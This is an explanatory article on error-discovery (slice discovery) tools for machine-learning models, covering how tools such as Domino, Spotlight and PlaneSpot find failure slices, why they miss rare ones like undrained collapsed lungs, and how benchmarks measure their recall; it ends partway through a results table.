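# False confidence from model debugging and auditing tools: missed failure slices and the need for representative test sets

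## What failure slices are and why a clean tool report can mislead

A machine-learning model can score well on average and still fail on one particular kind of case. Developers look for these weaknesses with error-discovery tools, which search a model's mistakes for groups of similar cases where it does badly. For language models, they also use auditing agents, which are language models that question and probe another model to find unwanted behaviour. Both kinds of tool miss many problems, so users can easily be too reassured when a tool finds nothing important.

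A slice is a group of cases that share a describable property, such as chest X-rays from one make of scanner or photographs of vintage cars. A failure slice is a slice on which the model does markedly worse than on the rest. Some papers call it an error slice or a blindspot. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, which introduced a search tool of that name, put the condition as an inequality:

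average score inside the slice < average score outside the slice − ε

The score can be accuracy or any other measure of success, and ε is the gap that the user considers serious. The paper's experiments used ten percentage points of accuracy. The mathematics doesn't require that value, and a gap that hardly matters in a photo-sorting app could be intolerable in a cancer screen.

### The collapsed-lung classifier

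The standard example comes from radiology. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that a great many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the collapsed-lung images in the test set by whether they showed a drain.

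The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung higher than a randomly chosen X-ray without one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without. Even at a threshold that flagged half of all X-rays without the condition, it missed 15% of the undrained collapsed lungs, compared with 1% of the drained ones. The model had learned, at least in part, to detect the drain used to treat the condition. It therefore did worse on the patients who most needed it, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill and patients with a drain already have a doctor's attention.

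The result also holds on other data. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained models on a different hospital's X-rays and found an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. When they tested the same models on ChestX-ray14, the gap widened, with an AUC of 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without. X-rays that show a drain but no collapsed lung form the opposite failure slice. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), 40% of a detector's false positives were images with drains, compared with about 16% expected if drains had played no role. Targeted changes to the model reduced the share to 19%.

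The problem persists in some newer models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared how well large pretrained medical models detected small collapsed lungs. With only a simple classifier added on top, all of them did no better than guessing when the image showed no chest tube, though further training helped. The gap can also be small. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, measured 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without for MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. However, their drain labels may be unreliable. A program labeled the X-rays without a collapsed lung, and it missed a visible drain in three of the five images the team checked by eye.

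### How an average conceals a slice

For example, a failure slice might make up 2% of a test set of 10,000 cases. The model might get 60% of the slice right and 96% of everything else.

| | Cases | Accuracy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure slice | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| All other cases | 9,800 | 96% | 9,408 |
| Whole test set | 10,000 | 95.3% | 9,528 |

Without the failure, overall accuracy would be 96%, so a slice where the model gets two cases in five wrong lowers it by only 0.7 of a percentage point. Few people would investigate a drop that small, and in practice nobody sees it, because there is no version of the model without the failure to compare against. Reading through the errors may not reveal the slice either. Only 80 of the model's 472 mistakes come from it, so a reviewer would have to notice what one mistake in six has in common.

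A high overall score is especially misleading when the small group a model fails on is also the dangerous one. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a doctor and an AI system that each detect 95% of cancers, where 5% of cancers belong to a rare, aggressive type. The doctor has trained hard to recognise that type and makes mistakes mostly on slow-growing tumours. The AI could miss every aggressive cancer and still detect 95% of cancers overall.

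An average also depends on the mixture of cases in the test set. In the study by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, half the collapsed lungs in the baseline test had drains, and the baseline AUC of 0.81 is exactly halfway between the two subgroup figures. More drains would have raised it with no change to the model. The share of drains in ChestX-ray14 is somewhat uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put it at 80% of the collapsed lungs in their test set, but if they compared both subgroups with the same X-rays of patients without the condition, that share implies an overall AUC of about 0.91. Their reported 0.87 fits a share nearer 60%, and the counts that Pedersen and colleagues give for their test set come to 63%. The share affects the overall AUC but not the figure of 0.77 for untreated patients.

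An average accuracy score can hide a model's failure on an entire diagnosis. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. Two of them recognised none of 432 collapsed lungs. Given one X-ray of a collapsed lung, both denied the condition in fluent anatomical language.

### Three common causes

Eyuboglu and colleagues used a survey of published failures to sort failure slices by three causes: rare cases, misleading correlations, and wrong labels concentrated in one group.

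Rare cases contribute little to the total error that training reduces, so a model can do badly on them and still have a low total error. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues showed this with a model that sorted everyday photographs into twenty broad classes. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. They found the same pattern in a hip-fracture detector that caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. Cervical fractures accounted for roughly seven of the twelve fractures the model missed.

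The chest-drain failure comes from a misleading correlation. A feature tends to accompany the right answer in the training data, so the model relies on it and fails on examples where the two don't occur together. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues produced such a failure on purpose. They selected celebrity photographs so that neckties and eyeglasses mostly appeared together, then trained a model to detect neckties. The model correctly classified 99.1% of the people without neckties, but only about half of the ones in that group who wore glasses.

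Wrong labels do the most harm when they cluster. For example, annotators from one country may misread another country's street signs, or an automatic labelling rule may fail on images from one scanner. In the photograph experiment, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong label, and accuracy on mountains dropped from 90% to 73%.

These causes overlap, and none of them alone determines whether a model fails on a slice. In a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal cases, and the model detected them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. Degenerative joint disease was four times as common, yet its AUC was 0.76. The original labels marked only 60% of the diseased joints as abnormal. The disease is also hard to see, so the team counted subtle visual features as a fourth cause.

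### Hidden stratification and the turn to automated search

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named the general problem hidden stratification, in which a dataset contains unlabelled subgroups and the model performs better on some than on others. The dataset did not record drains, so nobody could compute the drain figures without first labelling them, and a test on thousands of new images still produced a reassuring overall result.

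They compared three remedies. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, but this works only for subgroups they think of. A person can study the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may miss a pattern, especially a rare one. Or an algorithm can look for groups automatically. They tried a simple version of this, clustering the test images by the model's internal representation of them and comparing the clusters with the highest and lowest error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so the method had roughly rediscovered the failure without any drain labels. On the bone and joint X-rays, it separated almost nothing. They concluded that such methods could not yet guarantee the detection of important subgroups.

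Eyuboglu and colleagues say this work motivated slice discovery methods, which are algorithms that search a labelled dataset for failure slices nobody has named in advance. Their own method, Domino, groups cases by similarity and by type of error, then describes each group in words.

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a tool of this kind in *Slicing Through Bias* to recover the chest-drain problem, and also found a new problem in the detection of atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Among X-rays without atelectasis, heart-monitor cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst-performing group and 10% of those from the best. The drain finding also helped explain a known difference in accuracy between male and female patients, which was no longer significant once the team gave both sexes the same proportion of drains in the test set.

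Searches can also find failures that ordinary patient records do not reveal. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) adapted Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts and found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Breaking the results down by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no group with accuracy that low. The low-accuracy groups did not match any of those attributes well, so it is unclear what their members had in common.

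### What a clean report leaves open

A clean report is a tool's output that shows no important failure. The model may have none, or the tool may have failed to report a real failure slice or behaviour, which is called a miss. The opposite error is a false alarm, a reported failure slice on which the model does not do worse. A false alarm wastes time, but anyone can expose it by testing the reported slice on fresh cases. A miss is harder to catch because the report contains nothing to test.

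In the Domino paper's ethics statement, Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that debugging tools like theirs could give practitioners "a false sense of security" while models fail on important slices that the tool has not recovered. They call it critical that practitioners also keep running standard evaluations on "accurately-labeled, representative test sets".

A clean report can leave a substantial chance of a hidden failure. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has one important failure slice. The tool never raises a false alarm and finds such a slice 36% of the time, the rate at which Domino recovered known failures in its creators' tests. Of 200 such models, 100 have the slice, and the tool misses it in 64 of them. It also returns a clean report for the 100 models without the slice. So 64 of the 164 clean reports, or 39%, belong to a model with the failure. A clean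 report therefore lowers the chance of a hidden failure from 50% to 39%, which is not enough to justify releasing a medical device.

Keeping a separate test set matters because finding failures is a different task from estimating how often they occur. A good search focuses on cases where errors seem likely and ranks the worst groups first, so the cases it returns are a poor guide to frequency. Twenty striking errors found this way could be all there are, or a few out of thousands. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the output of slice discovery methods as candidates that must be validated separately from the search that proposed them.

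Estimating a model's error rate requires cases drawn without regard to whether the model fails on them, so a search for failures cannot provide the estimate. In the example of 10,000 cases, the 4.7% error rate includes the 80 mistakes in the failure slice even if no one discovers the slice. But the overall rate does not show where the mistakes fall, so *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to identify relevant subgroups within the test set and evaluate each one separately.

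The test cases must also resemble the ones the model will be used on. If most collapsed lungs in a hospital archive already have a drain, a test set that faithfully represents the archive is still unsuitable for judging a tool meant to catch untreated collapsed lungs. The relevant figure for that tool is the 0.77 for cases without a drain.

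## How slice discovery tools work and where they lose slices

Most slice discovery methods follow roughly the same steps. They start with labelled cases and the model's predictions, turn each case into a list of numbers, and group cases with similar numbers. They then rank the groups by how badly the model does on them and show the worst few to a person, sometimes with a written description. Each step uses only the output of the previous one, so later steps rarely recover a slice that was lost early.

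Suppose a hospital gathers 2,000 chest X-rays to test a collapsed-lung detector, and 200 of them show a collapsed lung. The detector is right 95% of the time, and some of its 100 errors fall into two failure slices. It misses 32 of the 80 collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain and all four collapsed lungs in patients who were lying flat. Those four cases make up 0.2% of the dataset. The hospital's records don't mention drains or posture, so a slice discovery tool has to find both slices from the images and the errors alone.

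### Collecting the cases

The tool takes in the images, the correct labels and the detector's predictions. It uses these to calculate how wrong each prediction was, usually as a loss, a number that grows as the detector gives less probability to the correct label. The cases should come from outside the training data. Deep learning models often fit their training data almost perfectly, as Yu, Zou and colleagues point out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), so their few mistakes there are a poor guide to how they will do on new cases.

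A search can't find a slice that the dataset doesn't contain. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call this a major limitation of their tool, InfEmbed. Whether a dataset includes a rare slice is partly luck. If 0.2% of the hospital's X-rays belong to a slice, a random sample of 2,000 contains four of them on average, but it has about a 24% chance of containing two or fewer and a 2% chance of containing none. The hospital would need about 7,900 X-rays for a 95% chance of getting at least ten from the slice.

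Wrong labels can hide a slice too. If the person who labelled the X-rays missed the same four collapsed lungs as the detector, the detector's four errors would count as correct predictions.

### Turning each case into a vector

A computer can't easily compare two X-rays pixel by pixel, because a small shift of the patient changes every pixel. Tools therefore use a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. If drained and undrained lungs get nearly the same embedding, no later step can separate them.

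Domino uses a network called CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images to place a picture close to words that describe it. CLIP represents everyday photographs well, but Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that it is likely to do poorly on specialised images such as X-rays, so they trained similar networks on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. This approach depends on the reports mentioning the features that might matter. If radiologists seldom note that a patient was lying flat, the training does little to separate the four such cases from other cases of collapsed lung.

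Several other tools, including GEORGE, use the numbers from the last layer of the model under test, just before it produces its answer. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a good argument for this choice. The model computes its answer only from those numbers, so if drained and undrained lungs had exactly the same distribution in that layer, the model would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the two groups differ there, and the larger the gap, the easier they are to separate. An outside network like CLIP may represent the two groups the same way even when the model's accuracy on them differs.

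In practice the choice is less clear. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP produced better groups of photographs than the tested model's own layer did. The difference was much smaller for misleading correlations, probably because a model that relies on a feature such as a drain also has to represent it. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, found that the performance of tools using the model's own layer depended less on the kind of feature that defined a slice. But all four tools they tested did worse when the slice depended on whether a square was above or below the middle of the image.

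Many tools then shorten the vectors to make grouping faster or easier. Domino cuts long ones to 128 numbers by keeping the directions in which the whole dataset varies most. Four X-rays among 2,000 contribute very little to that variation, so Domino could discard the direction that sets them apart.

### How Domino groups the cases

Slice discovery methods look for areas of the embedding where a model gets many similar cases wrong. The simplest way to look for failures is to sort the cases by loss and read from the top, but this tends to turn up oddities. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) examined the highest-loss Amazon reviews for a model that judges whether a review is positive, and found that almost all of them had the wrong label. One review said that a CD was a waste of money but came with a rating of four or five stars.

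Domino does this with a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a share of the dataset, a centre and spread in the embedding, a rate at which each correct label occurs, and a rate at which each prediction occurs. Domino adjusts all of these to make the following quantity as large as possible:

log-likelihood = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

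Here i indexes the cases and j the clusters. P(j) is the cluster's share of the dataset, zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. P(zᵢ | j) is high when the case looks like the others in the cluster, and the last two terms are high when its label and prediction are typical of the cluster. A missed collapsed lung therefore fits best in a cluster of similar-looking missed collapsed lungs. Eyuboglu and colleagues call this an error-aware mixture model.

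The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to appearance. They set it to 10, and an example shows why a large value helps. Suppose a missed collapsed lung could belong to either of two equally large clusters of collapsed lungs. The detector predicts "clear" for 90% of the cases in cluster A and 30% of those in cluster B. With γ at 1, the prediction makes A only three times as likely as B. If the clusters have the same spread, this is cancelled when the case is closer to B by 2.2 in squared distance, measured in standard deviations. That is only about 0.02 per dimension over 128 dimensions, so appearance would nearly always determine the cluster. With γ at 10, the factor of three becomes three to the tenth power, or about 59,000.

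A large γ can also group cases that share a type of error and little else, while a small γ produces more coherent groups on which the model may perform well. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the groups seem incoherent and raise it when the model isn't underperforming on them.

Domino fits the clusters by alternately calculating how strongly each case belongs to each cluster and what each cluster looks like given those memberships. It starts by assigning every cluster to one combination of label and prediction, such as collapsed lungs that the detector missed. Starting from appearance alone produced clusters that mixed errors with correct predictions.

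Domino fits 25 clusters and returns the few in which the rates of labels and predictions differ most. If it isolated the undrained lungs perfectly, 100% of the labels in that cluster would be "collapsed" but only 60% of the predictions would be. A cluster of the four flat cases would rank higher, because the figures would be 100% and 0%. Opposite errors can cancel out in this score. A cluster of 20 missed collapsed lungs and 20 healthy patients wrongly flagged would score zero, because half the labels and half the predictions would be "collapsed", even though the detector got every case wrong. Domino's starting assignment makes such a cluster unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

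### Other ways to form groups

GEORGE clusters each class separately, so it would never group patients who have collapsed lungs but no drains with healthy patients who have drains, even though the model fails on both because it relies on the drain. Sohoni and colleagues found that standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary, looks for small ones that the first pass missed, and filters out those that seem spurious. It judges clusters by their Silhouette score, which compares how close each case is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. GEORGE then retrains the model to do better on its worst cluster, because it was originally designed more to improve the model than to report its failures.

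Spotlight doesn't divide up the whole dataset. It searches the model's last layer for a single round region with a high average loss. A case at distance d from the centre gets the weight

k = max(1 − τd², 0)

where τ controls how narrow the region is. Spotlight chooses the centre and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkℓ / Σk, where ℓ is the loss of each case. It also requires the total weight, Σk, to stay above a minimum size, or the region could shrink onto the single worst case. After finding one region, it reduces the loss of the cases inside and searches again.

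The method found that the Amazon review model consistently marked Spanish reviews as negative because it had learned only from English. But the loss doesn't distinguish a missed collapsed lung from a healthy patient wrongly flagged, so one region can mix both kinds of error. And because cases in the first region count for less in later searches, a second slice that overlaps it can become harder to find.

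Plumb and colleagues built PlaneSpot on the idea that clustering is easier in fewer dimensions. PlaneSpot takes the cases of one class and reduces the model's last-layer representations of them to a two-dimensional map. It adds the model's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, multiplied by a weight that the user sets, and then clusters the cases by these three coordinates. The team also inspected the maps directly for several large image collections and could see a number of known failure slices, but many of these formed small clusters or unusual shapes that standard clustering would probably miss.

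InfEmbed groups cases by which training examples affected the model's predictions on them, because Wang and colleagues wanted the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". It uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test case would change if someone removed one training example and retrained the model. Listing the influence of every training example would give an enormous vector, so InfEmbed computes a shorter one (100 numbers in most of the experiments) that approximately preserves these influences. It then clusters the shorter vectors with k-means.

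For a simple linear model, two cases tend to end up together when this product is large:

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

Here y is the correct answer written as ones and zeros, p is the model's predicted probabilities, x is the case's representation, and ′ marks the second case. The first part compares the errors and the second compares appearance. For two missed collapsed lungs that the detector each gave a 10% probability, the first part is 1.62. For a missed collapsed lung and a healthy patient wrongly flagged with equal confidence, it is −1.62. The method therefore tends to separate different types of error without a setting like Domino's γ.

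This can produce groups that no one would think to look for. In a photo classifier, InfEmbed put vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same slice. The training examples that most harmed those predictions all contained clock hands, which the model apparently confuses with snakes. A user still has to work out the shared feature from these examples. InfEmbed also needs access to the training data and the model's internals, whereas Domino needs only the predictions.

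Yu and colleagues link each case to its nearest neighbours and select cases that have high losses and many links to one another. The user sets the size of the slice in advance. At 5%, the tool would return 100 of the hospital's X-rays, so the four flat cases would come with at least 96 others.

### Merged slices and settings without an answer key

Even when the representation contains the right information, a tool can put two failure slices in one group. Plumb and colleagues planted one to three failures in each model they trained so that they could count the ones a tool missed. In their experiments on computer-generated images, merging explained a significant portion of all the tools' failures. A reported group matched a planted failure in those experiments only if at least 80% of the group's images belonged to that failure. A group made up half of images of undrained lungs and half of images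 from a faulty scanner would puzzle a radiologist, and it would match neither failure, so both could count as missed.

Fitting more clusters might separate the two slices, but it could also break a single slice into fragments. The best number depends on how many slices exist and how large they are, which is what the user is trying to find out. Plumb and colleagues tuned each tool on 20 practice setups with known failures and saw large differences in results between settings. A hospital can't tune a tool this way because it doesn't already know its model's failures. Even a single model may not have one best setting. In their tests, two values of Spotlight's minimum size performed almost identically on average but differed considerably in how well they found broad and narrow slices.

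Some tools replace obscure settings with ones that a user can understand. A variant called InfEmbed-Rule lets the user set a minimum size and a maximum accuracy for slices. It keeps splitting the data until it finds slices that meet both criteria or the groups become too small. But a user who sets the minimum at 25 cases still won't see a slice of 20.

### Ranking the groups and putting them into words

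The order matters because people read only the start of a long list. PlaneSpot multiplies each group's error rate by its number of errors. If the undrained lungs and the flat cases each had their own cluster, they would score 0.4 × 32 = 12.8 and 1 × 4 = 4. A vague cluster of 100 cases with 21 errors would score 4.4 and rank above the flat cases, even though the detector fails on every flat case. The formula is reasonable for removing as many errors as possible, but less suitable for finding a rare condition that the detector never catches.

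Many tools leave the user to work out what the cases in a group have in common. Domino also describes the group with a phrase from a prepared list. To choose the phrase, it averages the embeddings of the cases in the group and subtracts the average embedding for the group's most common class. If that class is collapsed lung, for example, the subtraction removes what collapsed lungs generally have in common and leaves what is specific to the group. Domino then compares the result with the embedding of each phrase and returns the closest match.

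Domino can describe a slice only with phrases from its list. For celebrity portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues used thirty templates such as "a photo of a [blank] woman". A language model filled in the blanks to produce 100,000 phrases, and they kept the 10,000 that it rated most plausible. For photographs of objects they used the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, and for X-rays they used a collection of about 160,000 texts from physicians' reports. Domino picks the closest phrase even if nothing on the list fits. The undrained slice is especially hard to describe this way because it is defined by the absence of a drain, which a report may leave out.

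A poor description can make a reader dismiss a good group. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) gives "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of a description produced by tools of this kind. In another case, Domino's method suggested the word "man" for a group of misclassified women.

### Tools that start from words

HiBug2 reverses the order by describing the images first and grouping them afterwards. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and possible values for each, called tags. It then gives every image a tag for each attribute. In the hospital's dataset, the attributes might include posture, image sharpness and whether there is a drain. A slice is any combination of tags, so each slice has a readable description.

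The number of possible tag combinations makes the search difficult. With 72 attributes and four tags for each, there are about 3.8 million ways to combine tags from three attributes. HiBug2 starts with single tags and adds one at a time. Adding a tag cannot increase the number of matching images, so once a combination matches fewer than ten, the tool can safely skip all more specific versions of it. It also drops any slice on which the model does better than on the broader slice it came from.

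Suppose 150 patients in the dataset were lying flat, four of them with a collapsed lung. This shortcut keeps the tag "lying flat" but drops "lying flat, collapsed lung" because it has only four images. If the detector misses those four and is right about the other 146, its error rate on flat patients is 2.7%, which is lower than its overall rate of 5%.

The tool can still return far more slices than anyone will read. Chen and colleagues counted any slice that scored at least 0.2 below the overall score as an error slice. They found 1,086 for a model that distinguished five kinds of bear, and 11,357 for a model that locates people's joints. HiBug2 lists the lowest-scoring slices first, which tends to put very small groups near the top because a few chance errors can lower their scores sharply.

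HiBug2 also tries to predict failure slices that the dataset doesn't contain. It replaces a tag in a known failure slice with a similar one, or uses GPT to suggest tag combinations likely to cause failures. The models did worse than average on these predicted slices. Predicting slices helps when data is missing, but someone still has to obtain images that fit each prediction.

A list of tags can't easily express how things relate to one another. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" could describe a bicycle behind a person or a person behind a bicycle. The tags "drain" and "collapsed lung" don't indicate whether the two are on the same side of the chest. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to address this problem. It applies full phrases, called hypotheses, to individual objects in a picture, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

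Some of GH-ESD's hypotheses come from a language model's general knowledge of what makes a task hard, and others come from captions of a sample of the images. A second model that handles both images and text then answers whether each object fits the hypothesis. The tool turns the raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

matching score = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

The tool then checks whether errors become more common as the matching score rises. It keeps the cases that score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and fits a straight line to the errors within a window that slides along the list. If the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, the tool accepts the hypothesis. In one example, it accepted a hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks and rejected one about very distant cars, where the trend was inconsistent. It could not reach a conclusion about cars largely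 hidden by trees because there were too few such cars.

This check helps with cases that the second model matched wrongly, but it can discard a real slice. If the detector fails on 60% of the matching cases regardless of how strongly they match, there is no trend to find, even though the error rate is very high. The tool also can't test a hypothesis that is missing from both sources. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated hypotheses may be incomplete and that the dataset may not represent some failures well enough.

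CB-SLICE takes its vocabulary from the model under test. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, designed it for concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts and then compute their answer from those predictions. A bird classifier might predict the size, the bill shape and the background before it predicts the type of bird. The tool starts by finding the concepts most likely to drive errors, scoring each one by how much the answer changes when the concept is forced on or off:

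T = (1 − c) · KL(answer with concept off ‖ original answer) + c · KL(answer with concept on ‖ original answer)

Here c is the model's probability that the concept is present, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. CB-SLICE averages T over the errors in each class and keeps the few concepts with the highest averages. It then groups the misclassified cases by the model's predictions for those concepts. To explain a group, it changes each concept again and measures how much this affects which group a case belongs to.

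These explanations can be specific. In one group, the model mistook land birds for water birds because it wrongly predicted they were medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. In another dataset, where the task was to add two handwritten digits, the tool found a group in which the model consistently read a 3 on the right as a 2. The tool can also show that the model predicted every concept correctly and still got the answer wrong, which often means that combination of concepts was rare in training.

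CB-SLICE needs a complete and accurate set of concepts, as Konforti and colleagues point out. If posture isn't among them, the tool can't name it as the cause. The averaging can also hide a small slice. If the detector missed six collapsed lungs besides the four flat cases and the 32 without drains, the flat cases make up less than a tenth of its misses, so a concept that matters only for them would probably not make the list.

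### What happens to four cases in 2,000

Researchers often judge a tool by precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked cases in a reported slice that belong to the true slice. Even if Domino ranked the four flat cases highest, its precision at 10 would be only 0.4. A radiologist reviewing those ten X-rays would have to notice a posture that four of them share. The other tools also have rules that work against a slice this small.

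| Tool | Rule or setting | Effect on the four flat cases |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 25 clusters, averaging 80 cases each | They fill at most four places in the top ten |
| Spotlight | Region of at least 2% of the data for images | They supply at most a tenth of the required weight |
| PlaneSpot | Score of error rate × number of errors | Their score can't exceed 4 |
| InfEmbed-Rule | At least 25 cases, in a test on photographs | They are too few to report |
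| HiBug2 | At least ten images | The tool deletes the slice |
| GH-ESD | At least five cases in a window | They can't support a conclusion by themselves |
| CB-SLICE | Lower ranking for very small groups | They move down the list |

These limits are reasonable because a group of four errors can easily be a coincidence. d'Eon and colleagues tried regions as small as 0.1% of the data and found the smallest were too selective to show any pattern.

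More data helps with some limits but not all. In a random sample of 5,000 X-rays, a slice of this kind would have ten members on average and would meet HiBug2's minimum a little over half the time. Spotlight's minimum would grow with the dataset to 100 cases, so the slice would still supply only about a tenth of them.

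## How many known failures the tools recover

Nobody can count the failures a slice discovery method misses on an ordinary model, because no one has a complete list of that model's failures. Chen and colleagues used HiBug2 to find about 500 error slices in CLIP, which could be most of CLIP's failures or a small fraction of them. To count misses, researchers need a model with known failures, and they usually get one by planting a failure during training. They then run the tool without giving it any information about the failure and check whether the failure appears in its output.

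Researchers used to judge these tools mainly by inspecting some of the returned groups and deciding whether they made sense. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that this is subjective and can't reveal groups the tool missed. The error rate of the reported groups isn't an adequate substitute because, as Plumb and colleagues note, a random sample of a model's mistakes has a high error rate even if the images have nothing in common.

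### Domino's 1,235 tests

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests, each with a dataset, a model trained on it and at least one known failure slice. Of these tests, 984 used everyday photographs or celebrity portraits, 221 used chest X-rays, and 30 used recordings of electrical activity in the brain.

The team planted one kind of failure for each of the three common causes. They created rare slices by cutting a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class. They created misleading correlations by selecting images so that the target correlated with another feature at between 0.2 and 0.8. They created slices with wrong labels by corrupting between 1% and 30% of the labels in one subclass. A test counted only if the model's accuracy was at least ten percentage points lower on the slice.

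Domino identified 36% of the slices, and no earlier tool identified more than 23%. These figures depend on how closely a reported group has to match the planted slice. The paper requires the group's precision to exceed a threshold, β, but doesn't give the value of β.

Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, and the tools also struggled when the planted cause was weak. In the necktie example, Domino's ten top-ranked images were all correct, each showing a person with glasses and no tie. But the correlation in that example was 0.8, the strongest in the benchmark's range.

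A much simpler method beat Domino on photographs with misleading correlations. It groups cases by their correct label and the model's prediction, so all the false positives are in one group and all the false negatives in another. This works when one feature causes most of the errors of a given type, as glasses did for neckties. Correlations accounted for 706 of the 1,235 tests, so a developer might find many of the benchmark's failures by reading through the false positives.

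The 36% could also understate what Domino found. A trained model may have failures that nobody labelled, and the 36% doesn't include these even if Domino reports them. The team therefore also simulated models whose errors outside the planted slice followed no pattern. Domino usually did better on these, but the simulated failures were also larger. On photographs, the simulated model was right 40% of the time inside the slice and 75% outside it, a gap of 35 points, whereas a trained model needed a gap of only ten points. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement came from removing other failures.

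### Why precision at 10 is not recall

Eyuboglu and colleagues scored each tool by precision at 10. For models with several failure slices, *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) matched each true slice to the reported group with the highest precision at 10, then averaged these scores over the true slices. Later papers have used the same method.

Recall is the share of the slice that the tool finds. Suppose a dataset contains 80 X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain, and the ten top-ranked X-rays in one reported group all come from this slice. Precision at 10 is 1.00, but if the other 70 are scattered across groups that nobody will read, recall is only an eighth. That may be enough in practice, because a radiologist who sees ten clear examples can recognise the pattern and look for the rest.

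The measure can make a tool look better than it would be in ordinary use, for two reasons. It uses the answer key to choose the best-matching group, while a developer has to notice that group among the others. It also ignores groups that match nothing, so a tool that returns thousands of groups gets thousands of chances to match. An average of 0.5 could mean either that the tool found half the slices perfectly and missed the rest, or that it found a muddled version of every one.

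### SpotCheck's stricter definition

Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, a benchmark that takes recall into account. A reported group belongs to a true slice if at least a share λₚ of its images come from that slice. A tool covers a true slice if the groups that belong to it together contain at least a share λᵣ of its images. The two main measures follow from these definitions:

discovery rate = true slices covered / all true slices

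false discovery rate = reported groups that belong to no true slice / all reported groups

If a model fails on zebras, for example, a tool can cover the slice with two groups, "zebras with people" and "zebras without people". If it reports only the first group, and that group is a minority of the slice, the slice counts as missed because a user would draw too narrow a conclusion.

The false discovery rate counts some real failures as false discoveries. For example, it includes an even mix of two planted slices, even though the model fails on every image in it. The team also excluded from this measure any model for which a tool found no planted slice, which probably makes the tools look better than they are.

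SpotCheck's images are computer-drawn shapes, and the model's task is to detect whether an image contains a square. The team planted failures by mislabeling every training image in the chosen slices. The resulting models were right about 99% of the time outside those slices and almost never inside them, which left little room for other failures. Each tool could return up to ten groups per model.

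Plumb and colleagues then repeated the experiment with COCO, a large collection of photographs with labeled objects. In one case, the model had to detect animals, and the planted failures were zebras and elephants with people. Photographs are harder, so the team lowered both thresholds from 80% to 50%.

| Tool | Discovery rate, drawn shapes | False discovery rate, drawn shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
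|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

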